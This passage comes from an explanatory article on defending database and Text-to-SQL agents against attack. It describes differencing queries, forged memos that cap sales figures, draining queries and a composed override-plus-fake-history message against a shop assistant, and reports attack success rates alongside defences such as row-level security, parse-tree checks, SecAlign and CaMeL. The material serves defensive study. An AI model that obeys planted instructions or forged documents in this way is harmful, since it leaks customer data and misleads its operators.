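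A claim may influence a model even when the model can report that it cannot check the claim. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) found that models could correctly state that they had no way to verify someone's identity, and warns developers not to base tool access on a model's assessment of who is asking. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent detected an impostor in one chat channel by checking the account's ID, but accepted the same false name in another.

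Query rewriting avoids this problem because it takes the user's identity from the website's login.

### Two permitted totals and one taxpayer

A user can also obtain protected data without breaking a rule or pretending to be someone else. Wang and colleagues give an example from a tax database. The agent may report total tax for large groups but must not disclose what any individual paid. Suppose the database contains these records:

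| Region | Taxpayers | Total tax |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | £41,000 |
| South | 240 | £2,160,000 |
| East | 310 | £2,480,000 |

A user first asks for the total across all regions, and the agent writes:

```sql
SELECT SUM(tax) FROM taxpayers;
```

The answer is £4,681,000. The user then asks for the total without the North:

```sql
SELECT SUM(tax) FROM taxpayers WHERE region <> 'North';
```

This time the answer is £4,640,000. The user subtracts one from the other:

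£4,681,000 − £4,640,000 = £41,000

Since the North has only one taxpayer, £41,000 is exactly what that person paid. Statisticians call this a differencing attack. It works for any two groups that differ by one person, however large the groups are.

A common safeguard is to refuse totals for small groups. If the minimum were ten people, the database would reject a direct question about the North. But a minimum applied to each query separately would not stop this example, because the first query covers 551 people and the second covers 550. According to Wang and colleagues, the missing controls that allow such attacks include minimum group sizes, limits on the number of queries, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to the answers.

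Like the two questions about O'Brien's review, this attack combines steps spread over time, so checking each query on its own would miss it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) makes the same point about any attack that builds up over several actions.

Recording each user's queries would help but would not fully solve the problem. Two colleagues could ask one question each and compare the answers, and a shared database account would hide who asked what. A user can also hide the two important questions among many harmless ones, a method described in *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a study of privacy in database interfaces that use language models.

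In a second version of the technique, the attacker gives the agent one broad task, and the agent chooses the queries and combines the results itself. This requires less skill than working out the sequence of queries, but the original request may reveal more to a detector. On BigQuery, both versions succeeded in 12% of cases. The only successful hijack on Databricks in the entire test used the second version.

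### Misleading evidence

The commercial services did much worse when the attacker wanted a wrong answer instead of a forbidden action. The two most successful techniques exploit how an agent chooses between conflicting sources. In one, an uploaded document contradicts the data in a table. In the other, a forged policy document appears newer or more complete than the genuine one.

| Technique | Open-source agents | BigQuery | Databricks |
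|---|---|---|---|
| Document that contradicts the data | 0–100% | 84% | 80% |
| Forged policy document | 8–68% | 88% | 80% |

In the shop, a false memo might tell analysts to count any order for more than ten teapots as exactly ten, supposedly to keep unusual orders from distorting the average. The agent follows the memo and reports sales that are too low. Wang and colleagues found that such payloads, which present a cap on the data as ordinary statistical practice, worked with all four models on DB-GPT.

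Database permissions and SQL checks have nothing to block in these attacks, as with Pedro and colleagues' falsified answer. The strong policy instructions on Databricks did not prevent them either, perhaps because the agent had no rule about which source to believe. The researchers recommend giving it such a rule and recording where each piece of evidence came from.

The high rates need qualification because these attacks partly test whether the organisation has told its agent which documents are genuine. An employee who received an official-looking memo might follow it too. On BigQuery, the researchers supplied the misleading evidence as plain text, bypassing the service's usual step of extracting text from a file. The result therefore shows only how BigQuery's agent responds to false evidence that reaches it, and some of that evidence might be lost in extraction.

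### Queries that waste resources

The draining attacks make the agent do too much work, and they need not break any rule. Someone could ask the shop's assistant to compare every customer with every other customer, which produces one query that takes a lot of computation. They could also ask it to keep searching for unusual orders until it is certain it has missed none, which may produce an endless series of small queries.

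Databricks was especially susceptible to requests that caused long searches. Requests that sent the agent down many unproductive lines of investigation succeeded in 76% of cases, and requests that led it in circles succeeded in 80%. The corresponding rates on BigQuery were 16% and 0%. A careful analyst also explores several possibilities and checks the results, so the agent has difficulty recognising when further work is pointless.

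Single resource-intensive queries had the greatest effect on LAMBDA, where they took an average of 46 times as long as a normal request. Eight exceeded the researchers' 30-minute limit. One query paired every row of a table with every row of another, and each table had 13.8 million rows, which makes about 190 trillion pairs. LAMBDA could not cancel a query once the database had started it, so the agent stopped responding. A time limit on each query would have ended that one, but stopping a series of quick queries requires a limit on the whole task.

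## Defences that do not depend on recognising an attack

A time limit ends a runaway query whether or not anyone has recognised it as an attack, whereas a detector helps only with attacks it recognises. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to a defence still defeat many published defences, including their own. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues accept that a detector makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to deceive two models instead of one, but they do not think any detector can guarantee protection. According to Damianakis and Psounis, most researchers now share David C's view that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it.

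Developers can contain an attack through the database, a check on the SQL statement, the model's training or the design of the whole system. The first two don't depend on a model.

### Limits that the database enforces

A least-privilege account has only the permissions that its job requires. For the shop's public assistant, an administrator could create one in PostgreSQL like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_assistant LOGIN;
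GRANT SELECT ON products TO shop_assistant;
GRANT SELECT (product_id, text) ON reviews TO shop_assistant;
```

A new database account normally has no access to existing tables, so an account given access only to the products and the text of the reviews cannot read who wrote them. If an attacker gets the model to query `customers`, the database returns an error. Write permissions can also be limited to a single column, such as the ticket priority in TrendAI's ransomware test.

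In the LangChain study, a read-only account stopped all four attacks that changed data. But PostgreSQL lets every account call new functions by default, and a function can run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's. A read-only account may therefore be able to change data through a function that someone wrote for another purpose, unless the administrator withdraws access to it.

The main drawback of restricting each account's access is the work of deciding what it needs. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, the databases in Spider 2.0, a benchmark based on real company workflows, often have more than a thousand columns. With that many columns, granting access to everything is much quicker than choosing which ones each account needs.

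Table permissions are also too coarse if the assistant has to tell customers their own details. Row-level security solves this by attaching a condition to the table itself:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_row ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO shop_assistant
  USING (id = current_setting('shop.customer_id')::int);
```

The administrator would also give the assistant permission to read `customers`. When O'Brien logs in, the website stores his number, 31, in the session setting `shop.customer_id`. The database then applies the condition whenever the assistant's account reads the table, even in a join or a subquery. This works similarly to Pedro and colleagues' query rewriting, but the developer doesn't have to write software that finds every mention of the table.

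Row-level security has exceptions that administrators may not expect. By default, it does not apply to a table's owner. It also does not apply to roles with a special exemption, such as the role in the Supabase demonstration. A view normally reads its tables with the permissions of the view's owner, so it can expose rows that the policy would hide.

The policy above also relies on the session setting being correct. PostgreSQL allows an ordinary `SELECT` to call a function that changes such settings, so an attacker who gets the model to write that call could impersonate another customer. The developer can block the function by checking each statement, or give each user a separate database login. Separate logins are practical for twenty staff, but less so for thousands of website visitors.

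The protection also depends on whose identity the policy uses. In the Supabase scenario, a policy based on the developer's identity might not have protected the tokens, because a developer may be entitled to see them. An agent that processes strangers' messages is safer if it has less access than the person who started it.

To guard against the draining attacks, an administrator can set a time limit for the account:

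```sql
ALTER ROLE shop_assistant SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

The account can change this default during a session, so the software should also be able to cancel a query from outside that session. Databases can estimate the work a query needs before running it, although the estimates are sometimes far off. BigQuery, which can charge by the amount of data a query reads, lets developers set a maximum and refuses queries that would exceed it. The whole task still needs limits on its queries, model usage and time, because many small queries can add up.

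*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* reviewed 41 papers on defences and found none that protects a system's availability. A shop would therefore have to set its query limits based on its own traffic, and a limit that stops an attack may also stop an analyst's slow but legitimate report.

### Checking the structure of a statement

A database account can't distinguish between a sensible query and an odd one if both use permitted tables. A check on the generated SQL can be more selective, provided that it examines the statement's structure. Suppose the owner wants to find products whose reviews mention a drop in quality:

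```sql
SELECT name FROM products
WHERE id IN (
  SELECT product_id FROM reviews WHERE text LIKE '%drop%'
);
```

A keyword filter that bans "drop" would reject this harmless query. A parser, the software that works out the grammar of a statement, instead turns it into a syntax tree:

```text
SELECT
  column: name
  table: products
  condition: id is in the result of
    SELECT
      column: product_id
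      table: reviews
      condition: text contains the value 'drop'
```

In the parse tree, "drop" is a value to search for, not a command. The software checks every statement type, table and function in the tree against lists of permitted ones. The developer might permit a single `SELECT` on `products` and `reviews`, with functions for counting and averaging. The software rejects anything else, including commands the developer never thought of.

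Keyword matching can also let harmful statements through. Some of the tools described earlier approve a statement because it begins with `SELECT` or `WITH`, but in PostgreSQL a statement that begins with `WITH` can contain a deletion further on. The deletion has its own branch in the parse tree, so a check of the tree can find it.

The parser used for this check must follow the same rules as the database, or the check may approve a statement that the database interprets differently. Generating new SQL from the approved tree, instead of passing on the model's original text, reduces this risk. The check must also identify which table each name refers to, since two schemas in a database can contain tables with the same name. Views and functions need particular care because the tree shows only their names, not the tables they read.

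Pedro and colleagues' results with a `SELECT`-only check support restricting the type of statement, but do not show whether lists of permitted tables and functions work. If the assistant needs the `customers` table for legitimate questions, such a list will also allow a query for every customer's address. The database therefore has to limit which rows the assistant can read.

A developer could also apply the restrictions while the model is writing. In grammar-constrained decoding, software limits the model to tokens that keep its output within a given grammar. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* presents the technique as a way to improve Text-to-SQL generation and reports partial gains in accuracy on one large benchmark. A grammar without `UPDATE` could also improve security. The software would still have to check the statement before execution if the model runs on someone else's servers or if another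 program can change its output.

### Choosing from prepared queries

The strictest control over the statement is to let the model choose only from those that programmers have prepared. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern. The shop might offer these two queries, among others:

```sql
SELECT name, price, stock FROM products WHERE price < $1 AND stock > 0;

SELECT email FROM customers WHERE id = $1;
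```

The model supplies the maximum price for the first query. For the second, the website takes the customer's ID from the login, and the model cannot change it. An attacker may get the model to choose the wrong query or an absurd price, but the query will only return an answer that the attacker could have requested openly.

The software must also keep the query results away from the model, which it can do by displaying the rows in a fixed layout. An instruction planted in a review then has no effect, because no model reads it. If a model writes the final answer from those rows, it still reads the instruction.

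Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a variant for customer service in which software compares the question's vector with those of a list of permitted requests. If one is similar enough, the software runs that request. An attacker can manipulate the comparison, but every request on the list is presumably safe. A legitimate question fails if it resembles nothing on the list.

The same paper proposes context minimisation, a less restrictive measure against direct attacks. The model turns the question into a query, and the software deletes the question before a model writes the answer. A customer who tells the assistant to offer a large discount can influence the query, but the model that writes the reply never receives that instruction. The answer may be less helpful, though, because the model no longer has the customer's exact question.

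The developer could give the website's customers the prepared set of queries and reserve model-generated SQL for a few analysts, who need to ask questions that no programmer anticipated.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

Prepared statements keep commands separate from values in the database. *StruQ* (2024) proposes a similar separation for the model. Software puts the instruction and the data in separate, marked parts of the input, and training teaches the model to obey only the instruction part. The paper reports that the trained models were secure against a wide range of injections written by people, with little loss of usefulness, and were more resistant to attacks produced by automatic optimisation.

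*SecAlign* (2024) adds examples of good and bad responses. Suppose the instruction is to summarise a review, and the review ends with a request to name the capital of France. A summary is the preferred response, and "Paris" is the rejected one. Training then reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(*g* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*g* | *x*)] − β log [π(*b* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*b* | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the input with the planted request, *g* is the good response and *b* is the bad one. The model in training gives a response with probability π, and the original model gave it with probability π₀. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the summary becomes more likely, and "Paris" less likely, than under the original model.

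When Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on a larger model, they found a serious side effect. They then developed Meta-SecAlign to correct it. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on SEP, a test with instructions planted in text | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Attack success on InjecAgent, a test of agents with tools | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
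| Attack success on AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Success of an optimised attack | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign had a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 6.2% of its ordinary tasks. The 0% is therefore weak evidence of security, since an agent that does almost nothing is hard to misuse. SecAlign's training had always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in AgentDojo was often the user's own request.

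Meta-SecAlign moves about half of the planted instructions to the beginning and takes its example responses from the model itself instead of an older one. Both changes were necessary, because the agent completed only 15.5% of tasks with either one alone. With both, it completed more tasks than the undefended model's 59.8%, but this increase occurred only with Llama 3.3, and the researchers could not fully explain it.

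The optimised attack in the last row used the model's internal calculations to search for effective text, and succeeded almost half the time. Meta-SecAlign did much worse in a later evaluation, *SecOPD* (2026). Fixed attacks succeeded in 28.9% of cases, but an attacker trained against the defended model succeeded in 94.0%, close to the 97.9% for an undefended model. With SecOPD's own training method, an attacker trained specifically against the defence succeeded in 9.0% of cases. That is a large improvement, but Meta-SecAlign's worse results in later testing are a reason to wait for other researchers to test SecOPD's method.

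Training of this kind addresses only part of the problem in a Text-to-SQL pipeline. Chen and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so their defence does not cover direct injection. An attack that a visitor types into the shop's assistant arrives in the part of the input that the model is trained to follow. The defence can help against a planted review, but only if the developer puts fetched rows in the part reserved for data. LangChain's original script had no such part because it mixed everything together. The researchers also did not test injections split across several pieces of untrusted text, such as half an instruction in each of two reviews.

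Results from commercial models suggest that resistance depends on what the attacker wants. In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 0.2% of AgentDojo cases but 52.6% of SEP cases. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 2.3% and 74.6%. AgentDojo's attacks are meant to make an agent misuse its tools, whereas SEP's mainly affect the text of the answer. A model that refuses to send a stolen email address may still repeat a false statement that a teapot is sold out, although the tests differ in other ways too.

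The trained models need no extra computation when in use. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that most companies use closed models they can't retrain. These companies therefore depend on the vendor for this protection. *SecAlign* itself says the method is not a standalone solution.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that a model may follow any instruction it reads. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They apply this principle to an agent that queries several databases and uses Python to analyse and chart the results.

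In the first redesign, a model writes the SQL and the Python code, but only the code processes the returned rows, so no model reads an instruction planted in a review. The agent can still write one query and chart the result, but it can no longer check whether the result answers the question.

The researchers also put the Python code in a sandbox, citing the flaw in Vanna as an example of the danger. A sandbox limits damage to the server, but the code can still reveal data through the analysis it was supposed to produce, and a malicious question can still influence the model that writes the code. The researchers considered asking the user to approve every step, but rejected this as impractical because the number of approval requests grows with every question and every query. They assessed these designs by reasoning about how the parts fit together and did not measure attack success rates.

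Reviews are difficult to handle with code alone, because the shop wants to know what customers wrote. One option is the paper's map-reduce pattern. The software sends each review to a separate model call, which may return only "positive", "negative" or "mixed", and ordinary code counts the answers. A planted instruction can at most change the label of its own review, which its author could also have done by writing a dishonest review. This works for counting complaints but does not produce a written summary.

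CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, allows more flexibility. It uses a privileged model, which plans, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. If the owner asks for a summary of the teapot's reviews, the privileged model sees only the request and descriptions of the tools. It then writes a short program:

```python
reviews = run_sql("SELECT text FROM reviews WHERE product_id = 7")
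summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these reviews", reviews)
show_user(summary)
```

The quarantined model may follow an instruction in a review and write a false summary, but it can't add a line to the program to email the customer table to someone. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, also records where each value came from. A developer can use this record to set policies, such as one that stops any value from `customers` leaving the company.

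Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in a setting close to Text-to-SQL. Text planted in public data tried to make a SQL agent query a private database. None of the five attempts succeeded, and the agent still answered every harmless question. With so few attempts, the results alone can't rule out a true success rate as high as about 45%. The stronger reason to expect a rate of zero is that the privileged model writes the query before any planted text arrives.

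They then divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *Average* | 12.9% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test can't show whether CaMeL added any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking that result to mean the model is immune in general, because adaptive attacks in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model tested.

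On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks in its original evaluation, but they cite an unrelated paper for the figure. Chang and colleagues found a much lower rate, but they used a different model and rewritten attacks, so the two results do not show a trend over time.

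Most failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. If the shop's owner asks about "blue teapots" but the table calls them "azure", an ordinary agent looks at the product names after its first query returns nothing. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already includes that step. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* argues that common benchmarks overstate how well such defences work, because the user's request usually specifies the whole task. It tested eight defences on tasks that require an agent to act on what it reads, and none combined strong protection, high task completion and speed.

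CaMeL also costs more to run because it uses two models. Tallam and Miller estimate that processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds, a long wait for a customer in a chat window. They suggest storing plans for common requests and using ordinary code to extract data from structured formats.

### When one protected agent instructs another

All the attacks that still worked against CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests exploited the way agents pass text to each other. In one demonstration, a database of job applicants contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' information to an outside address as well as to the intended recipient. An orchestrator, an agent that divides work among others, asked a SQL agent for information from this database. The orchestrator then put a summary into an instruction to a notification agent, which was supposed to send the summary to a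 colleague.

The planted text did not change the first two agents' plans, because their privileged models never received it. Each agent was secure by itself, but the combination was insecure because the orchestrator included the text in an instruction to the notification agent's privileged model, which then added the unauthorised email to its plan.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, uses two channels for messages between agents. One carries the instruction, and the other carries values that the receiving agent's privileged model can refer to but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. As in a parameterised query, placeholders stand in for anything that came from the database. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL in the tests, but it lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

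The protection depends on accurate records of where values came from. The current interpreter's records can be incomplete when an untrusted value determines which of two branches a program takes. Tallam and Miller also describe indirect leaks, such as a program that contacts a server once for every unit of a secret number, so that the server's log reveals the number.

Stored text poses a similar problem. Chang and colleagues point out that an agent may later treat an instruction saved in its memory as trusted guidance. This could happen in the shop if an agent copied a customer's words into a product description. The next program to read `products` would normally treat that text as written by staff, unless the software had stored the text's origin with it.

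### A composed request against the shop

Suppose customer 32 wants O'Brien's email address and a cheap teapot. Some weeks ago, the customer posted a review with an instruction to report the teapot as sold out. The customer now logs in and sends the assistant one message with four parts:

1. A claim that the shop has lifted the assistant's rules.
2. An invented earlier exchange in which the assistant gave out contact details.
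3. A roundabout request for ways to reach everyone who reviewed the blue teapot.
4. A request to reduce its price to £1.

The message combines an override, a completion-style prompt and obfuscation, and asks for a harmful query as well. Assume that the filter and the detector miss it and that the model fully complies:

```sql
SELECT reviews.text, customers.email
FROM reviews
JOIN customers ON customers.id = reviews.customer_id
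WHERE reviews.product_id = 7;

UPDATE products SET price = 1.00 WHERE id = 7;
```

A syntax-tree check that permits only a single `SELECT` statement rejects the whole submission. If the customer leaves out the price and tries again, only the first statement remains. The check rejects that too if `customers` is not on its list of allowed tables. But if the shop has listed the table so that customers can look up their own details, the query reaches the database.

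The account created earlier can't read the `customer_id` column in `reviews`, so the database would refuse the query with an error. If the shop had also granted access to that column so that customers could find their own reviews, the row-level security policy would still leave only customer 32's row visible in `customers`. The join would drop O'Brien's review because it would have no matching customer row. Customer 32 would receive only their own planted review and their own email address, even though the override, the invented exchange and the roundabout wording had all worked on the model.

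The planted review can still cause harm when someone else asks about the teapot. That person's question is honest, and the query for reviews is allowed. The table shows how each control would affect the three parts of the attack, assuming it were the only one in place:

| Control | Price change | O'Brien's email address | False "sold out" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account that reads only products and review text | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |
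| Row-level security on `customers` | Not covered | Blocked | Possible |
| Syntax-tree check with `customers` on its list | Blocked | Disclosed | Possible |
| Prepared queries with a fixed display | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Model trained to separate data | Not covered | Not covered | Less likely |
| CaMeL without extra policies | Not covered | Not covered | Possible, but it cannot trigger another action |

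Training and CaMeL do little against a malicious message from the user because both treat the user's instructions as trusted. Reading reviews is permitted, so the database's limits do little against the planted review. A public assistant faces both kinds of attacker and needs a control for each.

### What remains possible

An employee with permission to read every customer's address can ask the assistant for the full list and sell it. The SQL statement is valid, the account is correct and the policy allows every row. A limit on the number of rows per answer would slow the employee down, and a log of the person behind each query would help an investigator afterwards, but neither measure distinguishes a mailing list for a genuine promotion from one for a competitor. Both measures have the same limitation when planted text makes an agent misuse that employee's rights.

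A model that reads untrusted text to write a reply can still give false answers. The shop can reduce the harm by taking facts such as price and stock directly from `products` and displaying them beside the model's summary. A customer would then see "4 in stock" next to a claim that the teapot is sold out. This works only for facts held in a trusted column. Reviewers' opinions of the lid, for example, are found only in the untrusted text.

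Permitted answers can also be combined to reveal forbidden information, as the two tax totals were. Under row-level security, a user who can read only one row can't calculate a total for everyone. But an organisation that wants to publish totals has to make an exception, usually a view or function that reads all the rows, and an attacker can use it for the differencing attack. The exception therefore needs its own safeguards, such as adding noise to the totals, which protects individuals but makes the totals less accurate.
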